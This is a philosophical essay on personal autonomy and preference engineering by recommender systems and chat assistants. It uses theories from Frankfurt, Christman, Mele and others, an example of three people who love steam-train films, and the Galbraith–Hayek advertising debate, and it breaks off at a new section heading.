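# Whether people will direct their own goals when machines are highly capable and preferences can be engineered

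## What does it mean to direct one's own goals?

Self-direction means forming, examining and revising one's own ends, and acting on them. An end is something a person wants for its own sake, such as the company of friends or being a decent father. Philosophers usually call this personal autonomy. *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) describes it as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own and that do not come from manipulation or distortion. Kant and Mill both made the idea central to their ethics. Computing has given it new practical relevance, because machines can now do much of what people ask of them, and the software that picks what people see and answers their questions may also influence what they ask for.

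To direct her own goals, a person must be able to reason, control herself, and avoid constant self-deception. The desires she acts on must also be in some sense her own. Philosophers disagree about what makes them hers. Some look to whether she approves of them on reflection, and others to how she acquired them. Hardly anyone requires that they be free of outside influence. Cavalli notes in *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI* that the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis called the idea of a person wholly outside external influence "a philosophical fantasy". Self-direction also comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes basic autonomy, which nearly every adult has, from an ideal that perhaps nobody reaches. A person can also direct most of her life well and still be unable to stop smoking.

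### Ends, means and preferences

People want most things as a means to something else. Someone might want a taxi to get to the station, where she can catch a train to visit her sister. She wants to see her sister for no further reason.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, use a driverless taxi to show how people and AI systems divide this work. The passenger names a destination, such as a station, and the car works out the turns and the braking. Chai and Railton call what the human specifies the "end goal". Reaching the station is the car's end goal, but for the passenger it is a means to something else. So a machine can choose many of the means to a person's end without changing that end. People also change their end goals, whereas today's AI systems mostly get theirs from their human operators. Chai and Railton's explanation is that changing goals makes people flexible,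 while an agent with wired-in responses adapts poorly when its circumstances change.

Means sometimes turn into ends. A man takes up running because his doctor told him to, and three years later he would keep running even if the doctor withdrew the advice. People commonly acquire new ends this way, which is a reason to care who or what chooses the means.

A preference is a ranking of one option above another, and it may be shallow. At eleven at night, a woman may prefer watching another episode to going to bed, even though she has cared for years about being patient with her children in the morning. Some philosophers tie self-government to long-term plans, values or stable cares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) explains that they do so because a person lasts through time, so her point of view is more than her state of mind at a given moment. But people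 can also govern themselves while acting out of character, abandoning plans or rejecting values they have held for decades. A woman who decides at forty that her ambition was a mistake has not lost control of herself. An observer can therefore infer a preference from a single choice but very little about what lies under it, which matters for any software that has only people's choices to go on.

### Freedom from interference, options and capability

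Self-direction is easily confused with three other good things: freedom from interference, a wide range of options, and capability (the power to get what one wants, whether by one's own effort or through machines). Philosophical vocabulary does not help much in telling them apart. Garnett, in *Unity and Disunity in the Positive Tradition*, finds that writers use "positive freedom" to mean usable options or capabilities, psychological self-government, and self-realization, among other things.

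The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) describes a driver who turns left at a fork and right at a crossroads. There is no traffic or roadblock, and nobody is making her go either way. She takes these turns because she is desperate for cigarettes and the tobacconist is about to close, though she knows the detour will probably make her miss the train to an appointment she cares about very much. She would like to be rid of the craving. She has a working car and nobody is interfering with her, but she is not directing where she goes, and a faster car would not change that.

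In "Two Concepts of Liberty" (1958), Isaiah Berlin separated two questions that are easily confused in this case: over what area a person can act without interference from others, and what or who is the source of the control that makes her do one thing rather than another. The driver faces little interference but is not the main source of that control.

The reverse cases are just as common. A novelist whose government bans her books and opens her post faces plenty of interference, but she may have thought harder than most people about why she writes. A monk has given up most of his options, but he chose to do so at thirty-five, after a career and knowing what he was giving up. A retired fitter has decided to rebuild a wooden boat but cannot afford the timber, so he spends his Saturdays scraping off old paint. He has very little capability to achieve what he most wants, but the project is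 his own and he is doing what he can.

Self-direction still needs some freedom, some options and some power to act, though past a certain point more of these need not make a person more self-directed. It includes acting on one's ends, and a prisoner in solitary confinement can do little of that. Someone who has never heard of another way to live is also badly placed to revise the one she has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Christman holds that a Muslim woman who follows the fundamentalist doctrines of her family and community is free in the positive sense if she weighed those doctrines rationally, aware of other reasonable options that were genuinely available to her.

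If capability is the power to get what one wants, a person can increase it by wanting less. Berlin compared this to treating a wounded leg by cutting it off. By this definition, a perfectly contented slave is fully capable, because he can satisfy all of his desires. Similarly, any measure of how well a machine serves people can rise either because the machine has become better at supplying what they want or because their wants have drifted towards what it can easily supply.

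Berlin also warned that talk of self-mastery invites people to split a person into a higher, rational self and a lower one. Somebody who claims to know what the higher self wants can then coerce the actual person and call it liberation. He thought the Soviet Union and other dictatorships had abused the idea in this way. Defining self-direction as forming and revising one's own ends gives some protection against this abuse, because it leaves open what those ends are, and a self-directing person may well choose to spend evenings on the sofa.

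### The worry in two parts

Part of the worry is that if machines can supply almost anything a person asks for, what she gets will depend less on her skill, money and effort and more on what she asks for. The other part is that software may influence what she asks for. Cavalli argues that software increasingly shapes the surroundings in which people form their preferences, in real time and often without their noticing, as when a recommendation algorithm and its user continually influence each other. His essay is philosophical and does not measure the size of the effect.

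Highly capable machines that didn't influence what people want would be something like an excellent household staff. Weak machines that strongly influenced what people want would be more like heavy advertising. The combination is new because people could get nearly anything they wanted, but someone else would have partly determined what they wanted. Some also suspect that being able to get nearly anything may itself weaken people's ability to direct their own goals.

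The means to do people's work and influence their preferences are arriving quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps, largely on their own) can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that by mid-August the agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday. By November, they were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). They are weaker at work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the evaluation nonprofit METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and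 GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. People still set the research priorities at OpenAI, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write. Online services already reach many people, with Facebook and YouTube each having billions of monthly users and the most popular chat assistants about a billion.

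### How companies train feeds and chatbots

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the posts, songs, films or products a person sees. The list she scrolls through is called her feed. To build the system, a company logs every item it shows, who saw it, and what that person did next, such as skipping it, watching for forty seconds or replying. Its engineers use a very large number of these records to train a model that predicts how a given person will respond to a given item. They then decide how much each kind of response counts in ranking the items.

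Suppose a video site scores each video by adding the number of minutes it expects someone to watch to twenty times the chance that they will comment. A film about refitting a boiler, with nine expected minutes and a 4% chance of a comment, scores 9 + 0.8 = 9.8. A recipe clip with two expected minutes and a 10% chance scores 2 + 2 = 4, so the site ranks the boiler film first. What the person does next becomes new data for the site's prediction model, so the videos the site showed yesterday influence its predictions today.

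Engagement means clicks, watch time and replies. Some companies also use answers from user surveys, but a system tuned only for engagement has no input stating what the viewer wants from her evenings. Systems also differ in their horizon, which is the number of future steps they count. The simplest count only the response to the next item, while others count later results, such as whether the person is still visiting in a month. Engineers usually train these longer-horizon systems by reinforcement learning, in which the software makes choices, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards choices that tend to be followed by higher rewards.

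A chatbot, by contrast, starts with pre-training, in which engineers adjust a large neural network until it is good at predicting the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. Chai and Railton stress that nobody programs rules into the network, which learns from a great deal of data by a fairly generic method. It can then continue almost any text but is not yet much use as an assistant, so the developers first train it on sample answers of the kind they want. Then raters compare pairs of answers to the same request, and the developers train a second network, the reward model, to score answers in a way that predicts which one the raters will pick. In the usual version, if one answer scores a point higher than the other, raters should pick it about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then moves the chatbot towards answers that score well. The raters may be hired workers,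 ordinary users pressing a thumbs-up button, or another AI model applying written principles.

Developers also use reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer. The method has driven much of the recent progress in those areas, but Newsroom America notes that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Both problems apply to advice about what to do with one's life. A person can say within seconds whether she liked the advice, but it may take years to find out whether she was right to follow it, and by then the outcome is unlikely to be included in anyone's training data.

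### Three people and some steam trains

Owen, Leila and Ruth spend most of their evenings watching films of people restoring steam locomotives. They watch much the same films, and each would rather do this than go out.

Owen picked up the interest from a friend. He sat through the first film out of politeness while the friend explained what a firebox does, but by the fourth, Owen was suggesting they watch. The friend's motives were partly self-interested, because the friend wanted company.

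Leila became interested in trains through a video feed tuned for watch time. After a video about bridges, she let a train restoration film play, so the system raised its estimate of how long she would watch such films and showed her more of them. Over some months, they replaced most of what she used to watch. Nobody at the company intended her to like trains or knows that she does.

Ruth more or less asked for her interest in trains. She had been spending her evenings arguing with strangers about the news, disliked what it did to her, and told an AI assistant that she wanted help acquiring a calmer hobby. This was a second-order desire, a desire about which desires to have. The assistant suggested several things, and trains were its idea. It proposed that she watch train restoration films at a fixed hour for a few weeks, and she developed the interest.

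No one coerces any of the three, they all have endless other things to watch, and each can get what they want at the touch of a screen, so they do not differ in interference, options or capability. Leila and Ruth both have an engineered preference, one that somebody, or a system trained toward a target, has deliberately or systematically produced. Only Ruth asked for the preference she has. Is any of them directing their own goals less than the others? If so, does the difference lie in what influenced them, what that influence was aimed at, whether they asked for it, or what they would say about it now?

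## What makes a goal a person's own?

Owen, Leila and Ruth all like films about steam locomotives, and none of them wants to stop. A philosopher deciding whether the liking is Leila's own might ask how it fits with the rest of her mind, how she acquired it, whether reasons could change it, how she relates to other people, or whether anything outside her ultimately caused it. Each approach has defenders, who mostly argue over cases far more extreme than a liking for films.

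Much of the argument is about moral responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, judging someone morally responsible roughly means crediting her with certain powers and seeing what she did as coming from her use of them. That is close to asking whether she governed herself. But a person could own a desire without deserving praise or blame for it, so judgments about responsibility are only indirect evidence about ownership.

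### Endorsement, values and plans

Philosophers call an account structural if it considers only how a person's desires and attitudes fit together when she acts. Most structural accounts start from Harry Frankfurt's essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971; reprinted in Watson, *Free Will*, 1982). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire about which desires to have, like Ruth's wish for a calmer hobby. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving in order to understand them better, but who doesn't want to take the drug or to be moved by the craving to take it. When a person does want a particular desire to move her to act, she has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition, and by forming it she makes that desire more truly her own.

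Frankfurt compares three addicts who will all certainly take the drug. The first hates his addiction and fights it, so he can truthfully say that a force other than his own moves him. The second never considers which of his desires should win. Frankfurt calls him a wanton and puts animals and very young children in the same class. The third is delighted to be an addict and would try to renew the craving if it faded. Frankfurt concedes that this man's will is not free, because the craving would win even if he didn't want it to. But he does want it to win, so Frankfurt concludes that the will is his own and that he takes the drug freely.

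The account handles the driver heading for the tobacconist well. Her craving seems to push her around, even though it is in her own head, because she wishes to be rid of it. The contented addict is harder to accept, but Frankfurt introduced him deliberately. In a footnote, he added that if someone else had carefully turned the man into an addict, he thought both of them could be fully responsible for his taking the drug, just as two people who flick separate switches for the same lamp at the same moment can each be fully responsible for the light. On this view, a want can be entirely a person's own even if it is entirely the result of someone else's work.

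In the essay *Free Agency* (1975), Watson objected that a second-order volition is only another desire. If a man wants to smoke, wants not to smoke, and wants the second desire to win, then he has three desires, and Frankfurt must explain why the third is more his own than the other two. The man might be as indifferent to it as the wanton is to his cravings. A fourth desire, about the third, would raise the same question, and so on. Frankfurt had anticipated this regress and argued that when a person identifies with a desire "decisively", the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no further question remains. Watson found this arbitrary, since stopping at one level does not explain why the desires at that level have any authority.

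Frankfurt later gave a better answer. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, he came to define a decisive commitment as one a person makes without reservation, feeling no reason to deliberate further. Later still, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he relied on a person's "satisfaction" with her motives, meaning that she feels no restlessness or resistance. People do stop deliberating when they run out of doubts, and doing so isn't arbitrary. But some people, such as those who have inherited conflicting traditions, have good reason to remain divided. A competent brainwasher would also try to remove a person's doubts.

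Watson's own account starts from the difference between desiring something and valuing it. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath without seeing anything good in doing so. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends she would say make up a good and defensible life, if she were calm and not deceiving herself. Her values and factual beliefs together produce judgements about what to do. She acts freely to the extent that those same values and beliefs also determine her actions.

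Watson's account avoids the hierarchy of desires, because people usually ask which action is worth taking rather than which of their desires should win. Watson also explains where questioning stops. A person can reject some of her values by appealing to others, but if she rejected them all at once, she would have no point of view left from which to do it.

Watson also does not count everything a person has absorbed from her upbringing as her own. A man brought up to think divorce is wicked may recoil from it even though he sees no justification for staying married. Watson notes that some desires affect a person's judgement only while they last. If the woman who stays up for another episode thinks it is well worth watching, but thinks so only while she wants to watch it, that opinion is poor evidence of her values.

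Frankfurt describes a mother who concludes that she has overriding reason to give up her child for adoption, finds that she cannot do it, and may be glad. This is a problem for Watson. His account implies that the judgement is her own and her attachment to the child is an obstacle, but the reverse seems true. A defender could reply that she did not really accept the judgement. But if her values are whatever motivates her in the end, there is no longer a difference between valuing and desiring.

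Michael Bratman adds that what a person does must fit her longer-term plans. This helps when her values don't settle a choice. A student may think medicine and music equally worthwhile. Once she has chosen medicine, an afternoon studying anatomy expresses her own direction in a way that an equally valuable afternoon at the piano may not. The woman who gives up her ambition at forty is still a difficulty for this view, because she directs herself by abandoning her plans.

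None of these conditions refers to a person's past. Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* describes a state that conditions people to love the lives it assigns them. In his 1982 introduction, Watson asked whether its citizens might have second-order volitions that work perfectly well, and added that this objection applied equally to his own account. Frankfurt accepted the result. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes him as writing that if a man is wholeheartedly behind a desire, and it fits well with the rest of his mind, for purposes of responsibility "it really does not matter how he got that way".

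### How the want arose

The philosopher Alfred Mele devised the best-known case against that claim, and Cyr retells it in *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, every day, and enjoys almost all of it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares about many things more than philosophy, for reasons she has examined and refined over many years. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. Without telling either of them, he hires psychologists to find out what makes Ann so productive, and then brainwashers to give Beth the same ranking of values and remove everything that competes with it. Beth now stays at the office into the evening to review a manuscript, which she would never have done before.

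Beth's mind now matches Ann's in the relevant respects, so Beth meets any structural condition that Ann meets. Anyone who thinks that Ann's late evening is her own and Beth's is not must therefore look at how each woman came to have her values.

In *Autonomy and Personal History*, Christman (1991) holds that whether a desire is a person's own depends on her attitude to how it developed. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, sets out Christman's conditions. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she attended. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Her reflection must also be free of self-deception and at least minimally rational, by which Christman means roughly that her beliefs contain no obvious contradictions and her preferences are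 not circular.

The old Beth would surely have fought what the dean did to her, so the new Beth's devotion to philosophy fails the test. Christman argues that more coherent desires could not have made that devotion her own. A brainwasher can condition someone so severely that she develops her whole life along the lines he laid down, and all her desires will then fit together. Christman also thinks it too weak to ask only whether she still identifies with a desire after learning where it came from, because severe enough conditioning could leave her identifying with it anyway.

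The resistance condition can exclude too much. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a person may endorse a desire but not the means by which others forced it on her. A man whose father bullied him into practising the piano might, at fifty, love playing and still hate how he learned. He would have resisted as a boy had he understood what his father was doing, but it is odd to conclude that his love of the piano is not his own. Christman later moved to a test of "non-alienation", which *Autonomous by default* (Quante 2012) examines. The pianist may pass this test, because knowing the history does not make him feel estranged from the music.

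A more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as inhibiting self-reflection. Hypnosis and exhaustion presumably do. But teachers, parents and friends also shape how a person reflects, so Christman needs a way to separate harmful influences from the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this is very hard to do without implicitly relying on the idea of self-government, which he set out to explain. He could reply that ordinary knowledge of psychology is enough for most cases. But it helps less with an influence that gives a person a desire she has no inclination to resist while leaving her ability to reflect intact.

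Mele makes less depend on what the person would think. He offers a condition under which someone is not responsible for an action:

- For years, her values ruled out her even wanting to do such a thing, and she was herself responsible for having those values.
- Very recent manipulation, to which she did not consent and for which she is not responsible, suddenly and radically changed her values so that the action attracted her.
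- After the change, either she cannot bring herself to do otherwise, or the only values that would let her do otherwise also came from the manipulation.

In one of his supporting cases, a woman who became exceptionally kind through hard work wakes up with the values of a ruthless killer, which someone gave her overnight. If she acts on them that day, it is hard to hold her responsible, even if she does so wholeheartedly.

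Mele requires only that a person lack the damaging kind of history, not that they have the right sort of past. He imagines Athena, who springs into existence with a full set of beliefs and values and the ability to shed any of them immediately. He is unsure that such a being is possible, but if she is, it would be strange to deny that she acts on her own values merely because she has never acted before.

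Cyr argues that even this is too much. Nobody chooses her starting character, so a child's first responsible actions must come from a character that is entirely a matter of luck. If a child can be responsible for those actions, he sees no relevant difference that would excuse Beth. Mele can answer that the dean destroyed values Beth was responsible for, and that a child has not yet built any such values. That difference is real, but it better explains why the dean wronged Beth than why her new values do not count. Religious converts also lose values they spent years building, sometimes overnight and without having asked to, and few people conclude that a convert's good deeds are not his.

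Cyr thinks Beth is responsible for staying late, but less so than Ann, because she has had less control over the character behind the decision. He compares this with learning about a villain's childhood halfway through a film, when the audience tends to blame the villain less but does not stop entirely. McKenna (2012) concludes that those who think history matters have not discredited those who think it does not. This seems fair, because the case of Ann and Beth shows that most people react differently to two women with matching minds, but someone who has thought about it can still decide that the reaction is mistaken.

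### Responding to reasons

A man grows up in an isolated sect that teaches him that outsiders do not feel pain. He endorses his contempt for them, it fits everything else he believes, and knowing how he acquired it does not trouble him. But nothing he could see or hear would change his mind, not even an outsider screaming in front of him. Some philosophers think his contempt is not his own because he cannot revise it in response to evidence.

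John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza require that the process behind a person's action be regularly receptive to reasons. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes them, the person must recognise reasons, some of them moral, in a pattern that an outside observer could understand and that is at least minimally grounded in reality. The pattern covers imagined circumstances as well as actual ones. Someone who would skip a concert if the ticket cost £500, but would pay £1,000, recognises the price as a reason not to go in the first case and misses it in the second, where it is stronger.

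Structural accounts require that a responsible person be able to make her behaviour fit her deepest values. Susan Wolf also requires that she be able to form, assess and revise those values by appreciating what is true and good. The man from the sect can act on his deepest values, but he lacks this second ability. Wolf can explain what is wrong even if nobody manipulated him and his teachers believed everything they taught.

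The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Othello to object to accounts of this kind. He kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes she has been unfaithful, though he had plenty of reasons to doubt it. Even if he was too jealous to take those reasons in, the murder still seems to be his own doing. If a person must grasp the facts for her wants to be her own, then many mistakes do not belong to the people who made them.

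Knutzen (2020), in *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy*, offers a way to reply. Philosophers use "autonomy" to mean several things, including authenticity (having attitudes that are truly one's own) and independence from the will or opinions of others. Knutzen thinks the capacity to discern and pursue what really matters is central and authenticity is secondary. On this approach, Othello's jealousy could be authentically his even though he falls short in the more important capacity. But the account then explains rather little about ownership, and more about a different good that people may have had in mind when they worried about ownership.

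Basing autonomy on genuine reasons also raises the question of who decides what really matters. Berlin's warning about people who claim to know what somebody's higher self wants has some force here. Christman objects that an outside standard of good reasons separates autonomy from actual people's decisions. Knutzen argues that an account based on genuine reasons need not have illiberal consequences. That seems right as far as it goes, because one can think that someone is missing something important without thinking that anyone may correct them by force. Fischer and Ravizza require only a minimal grip on reality, which leaves room for many different ways of living.

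A clever manipulator could give someone a mind that responds to reasons very well. Fischer and Ravizza therefore also require that the person take ownership of the process that leads her to act. She must see herself as an agent whose choices have effects, accept that she is a fair target for responses such as gratitude and resentment, and base these beliefs on her evidence. Ownership then depends on how she came to hold the beliefs, and Mele doubts that this is the right part of her history to consider. He describes Phil, a generous man who has long believed, on philosophical grounds, that nobody deserves praise or blame. Overnight, brain surgery gives Phil the opposite belief. The next day he spends several hours helping to build a house for a charity, as he often does. Phil fails the condition because his new belief did not come from his evidence, but Mele expects few readers to feel that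 he deserves no credit for his work.

### Self-trust and social standing

Relational accounts also include the influence of other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Paul Benson, and to Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, the idea that a person's reasoning counts as governing herself only if she has enough self-respect and self-trust to form a point of view that is truly her own. Other people can prevent her from developing that self-respect and self-trust.

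Consider a woman whose husband has told her for ten years that she misremembers things and cannot be trusted to judge people. She may still have values, plans and second-order desires, and she may respond well to reasons when she dares to. But when she concludes that she would like to go back to work, she treats the conclusion as another sign of her confusion. Her husband has damaged her self-trust, and a structural account can miss this because her desires may fit together once she has given up the ones he disapproves of.

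Baumann (2008), in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, separates two claims that relational theorists make. The causal claim is that people need certain relationships to develop autonomy and keep exercising it, which almost anyone can accept. The constitutive claim is that a person's social environment or standing is itself part of her autonomy. If that is right, two women with identical minds and pasts could differ in autonomy because one of them now lives under someone else's control.

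Some relational accounts are also substantive, meaning they require an autonomous person to hold a particular value or attitude, such as self-respect. On content-neutral accounts, she can value anything. The debate between the two often focuses on Thomas Hill's case of the deferential wife, which Knutzen discusses. The wife buys the clothes her husband likes and invites the guests he wants to see. She doesn't defer in exchange for his deferring to her on other matters, and she tends not to form interests and ideals of her own. She is proud of deferring, and nobody forces her to do it. On Gerald Dworkin's account, she is autonomous because she freely chose to be subservient. Benson and Andrea Westlund think her attitude itself shows a defect in her autonomy.

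Dworkin's verdict has some merit. As Knutzen explains, it accounts for the difference between the wife and a slave or a victim of brainwashing, because she does not need anyone to step in and protect her. A relational theorist can answer that whether she directs her own life and whether others may interfere are separate questions, and that granting her the freedom to live as she likes does not settle what lies behind her choice. But it is difficult to say when deference undermines self-direction. A nun who has taken a vow of obedience also defers a great deal, and many nuns seem to have thought harder about their ends than most of the people who feel sorry for them. It seems fairer to ask whether a woman trusts her own judgement enough to have given it up deliberately than to object to deference as such.

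### Manipulation and ordinary causes

Determinism is roughly the view that the past and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens. Compatibilists think that people could still be responsible for what they do if it were true, and incompatibilists think that they could not. All the accounts described so far are open to compatibilists. Cyr (2019), in *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*, sets out an argument against all of them at once, using a student named Beth whose professor has her secretly brainwashed into caring more about her studies. It has two premises:

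1. Beth is not morally responsible for choosing to study.
2. There is no difference relevant to responsibility between Beth's choice and any action of an ordinary person in a deterministic world.

If both premises are true, nobody in a deterministic world is ever responsible for anything. The second premise rests on the idea that factors beyond the person's control produced the action in each case. Garnett (2015) asks why it would matter who or what pulls the strings if a marionette could be free.

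Derk Pereboom's version, in *Living Without Free Will* (2001), has four cases. In each, a man named Plum kills a woman for his own advantage, endorses his motive and is able to respond to reasons. In the first, neuroscientists control his thinking from moment to moment. In the second, they only program him at the start of his life. In the third, his family and community rigorously train him to be selfish. In the fourth, he grows up normally in a deterministic world. Pereboom thinks that Plum is plainly not responsible in the first case and that no difference between one case and the next could make him responsible, so he is not responsible in the fourth either.

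A compatibilist can reply that it matters that the professor altered a character Beth already had, which ordinary causes do not usually do. Cyr describes a case without this difference. A goddess named Diana creates a fertilised egg, knowing that it will develop into an ordinary man named Ernie, who thirty years later will do something she wants done. She never intervenes again. Many people still judge that Ernie is not responsible. Some compatibilists reply that Diana's intention makes the difference, since ordinary causes have no intentions. Others, including Fischer and McKenna, think that another agent's intentions are irrelevant.

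Otherwise a compatibilist can accept that Beth does not differ from ordinary people in any way that matters, and argue that if they are responsible in a deterministic world, so is she. This may be hard to believe, but so is the conclusion that nobody has ever been responsible for anything. The argument shows only that we must judge the two cases alike, so it matters a great deal why manipulated people seem unfree. Sripada's *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* describes the disagreement. Incompatibilists think people are reacting to the victim's lack of ultimate control over her actions, which everyone would share if determinism were true. Many compatibilists think people are reacting to damage to her psychological capacities, which most people have not suffered.

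Some incompatibilists hope to defend self-direction by denying determinism. Robert Kane argues that people want to be the ultimate producers of their own ends, which would be impossible in a deterministic world. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if nothing earlier determined a person's attitude to her motives, it is hard to see how she determined it either. Kantians such as Christine Korsgaard argue instead that even if causes beyond a person's control settle what she will decide, she cannot infer from any fact what she has reason to do, so she still has to make up her mind.

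### The steam trains under each account

Suppose that Owen, Leila and Ruth would all say they are glad to like trains, would switch off a film if a friend rang in trouble, and trust their own judgement about as much as most people do. The last column of the table covers a flawless version of Leila's feed. She fully endorses the love of trains it has given her and would keep it after learning exactly how it arose, and her reasoning and self-trust are undamaged.

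| Account | Owen | Leila | Ruth | Leila with a flawless feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural (Frankfurt, Watson, Bratman) | Own | Own | Own | Own |
| Historical (Christman) | Own | Depends on whether she would have resisted | Own | Own |
| Historical (Mele) | No objection | No objection | No objection | Objection only after a sudden reversal of her values |
| Reasons (Wolf, Fischer and Ravizza) | Own | Own | Own | Own |
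| Relational: self-trust (Benson) | Own | Own | Own | Own |
| Relational: social standing | Own | Doubtful if the company has power over her | Own if she can dismiss the assistant | Doubtful for the same reason |
| Incompatibilist (Pereboom) | Not ultimately own | Not ultimately own | Not ultimately own | Not ultimately own |

For Leila as she actually is, the result of Christman's test depends on how she would react to an article explaining how her feed works. If it didn't bother her, she probably would not have resisted the feed's influence, and the interest is hers. She might instead feel cheated, which would suggest that she would have resisted. Films that start automatically one after another, late at night, may also inhibit self-reflection. If they do, her failure to resist is weaker evidence that the interest is her own.

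Mele's condition does not apply to her, because the change took months and reversed nothing she cared about. He wrote it for brainwashing, and he claims only that people who meet it are not responsible, so it does not follow that everyone else is responsible. But the case of Ann and Beth depends heavily on the speed of the change and on what the dean destroyed, which makes it harder to use against video feeds.

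Ruth meets the conditions of almost every account, although her interest is more deliberately engineered than Leila's. In a footnote, Christman claims that for any process said to destroy autonomy, he can imagine a person who would autonomously want her choices formed that way, as a means of governing herself. Ruth is a mild example of such a person. Owen also meets the conditions easily, even though his friend partly wanted company.

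### Who can disown a perfectly engineered want?

Most of the accounts have no objection left to the flawless feed. Frankfurt can accept this. On his account, nobody can tell Leila that she does not really want what she wants, but the same is then true of the citizens of *Brave New World*. Christman avoids that result only where the conditioning has inhibited reflection or the person would have resisted it, and a perfect engineer would make sure neither was the case. Wolf would object only if Leila could no longer recognise what is worth caring about, and would then object just as much if the interest had come from her grandfather.

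Mele can say that an engineered want is not the person's own if it arrived suddenly and overturned values she was responsible for. This leaves him little to say about gradual change, or about people whom someone has shaped since infancy and who so never had other values to lose. A theorist of social standing can object for as long as the company has power over Leila. But then her love of trains could stop being her own when a new owner buys the company, and become hers again if a regulator steps in, without anything changing in her. The company's power over her seems more like a reason to worry about her situation than a fact about her love of trains.

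Pereboom has the strongest grounds for denying that the engineered want is ultimately Leila's, but his position is also the hardest to accept, because he must say the same about her love for her sister. He can still object to the company's conduct on other grounds, but on his view ownership gives Leila no more reason to mind the feed than to mind Owen's friend. Whether engineering by others is worse than ordinary upbringing is then a separate question about what people may do to each other.

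Cyr's idea that responsibility comes in degrees suggests an answer with fewer drawbacks, if it carries over to ownership. He compares the newly altered Beth to a young child with a character she did not choose, who needs time to reflect on it, reshape it and come to endorse it. By the same reasoning, Leila's love of trains would be hers only to a small degree on the first morning, but might be thoroughly hers after five years of living with it, arguing about it and dropping the parts that bore her. This view gives up any sharp line between wants that are a person's own and wants that are not. The pace of influence also matters on this view, because a system that kept changing Leila's wants faster than she could think them over might never give her enough time to make any of them hers.

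## Is a want engineered by others worse than one formed by upbringing or advertising?

Parents, teachers, friends and advertisers gave people wants long before video feeds existed. So if Leila has a complaint that Owen does not, it can't be only that someone else gave her the want. Two economists debated much the same question about advertising around 1960.

### The dependence effect

John Kenneth Galbraith's *The Dependence Effect* (1958) attacks a standard argument for producing more goods, that people want them. Galbraith accepts that even a silly want can be worth satisfying. If demons attacked a man every morning and filled him with a passion for silk shirts or chamber pots, it would be kind to find him some. But if the man had bred the demons himself, and buying goods stirred them up further, he might be better off with fewer demons than with more goods.

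Galbraith thought that in rich economies, the process that satisfies wants also creates them, which he called the dependence effect. One person's purchases make her neighbours want the same things, and firms advertise to create demand for what they are about to sell. He compared people who ignore this to a humanitarian who collects money for hospital beds without noticing that the town doctor is running over pedestrians to keep the beds full. A family that wants ten things and has eight is two short. If it has eighteen twenty years later but wants twenty, it is still two short. Galbraith concluded that people may be no better off at a higher level of production than at a lower one.

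Friedrich Hayek replied in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961) that the premise was true but the conclusion did not follow. Apart from food, shelter and sex, people learn to want nearly everything by seeing others enjoy it. Nobody felt a need for literature before there was any, and Hayek said his own taste for Jane Austen clearly did not originate with him. Few people think less of poetry because schools deliberately instil a taste for it.

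Hayek also accused Galbraith of sliding from the claim that production influences wants to the claim that producers determine them. Every firm tries to make people want its product, but so do its rivals, and consumers also learn from each other. Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want, but he thought no producer could.

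Hayek is right that a want can matter a great deal even though production created it. Often production creates only a new means to an old end. Nobody wanted insulin injections in 1900, but people with diabetes already wanted to live. Galbraith is still right that when one process produces both the wants and the goods, the number of satisfied wants doesn't by itself show that anyone is better off. Someone defending novels has to point to what reading does for people, as Hayek did when he mentioned feelings they would not otherwise know. Likewise, a video site that gave people a taste for train films would have to show what the films do for them, not just how many they watch.

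Hayek's concession also matters, because how much control a producer has is a question of fact. He seems to have been mostly right about ordinary advertising. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Michael Phillips assembled a large body of evidence in 1997 and argued that some advertising is manipulative but critics vastly overestimate its power. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) applies Galbraith's worry to AI systems that recommend, persuade and personalise. Such a system could become very good at satisfying wants it helped create.

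### Do recommender systems give people what they want?

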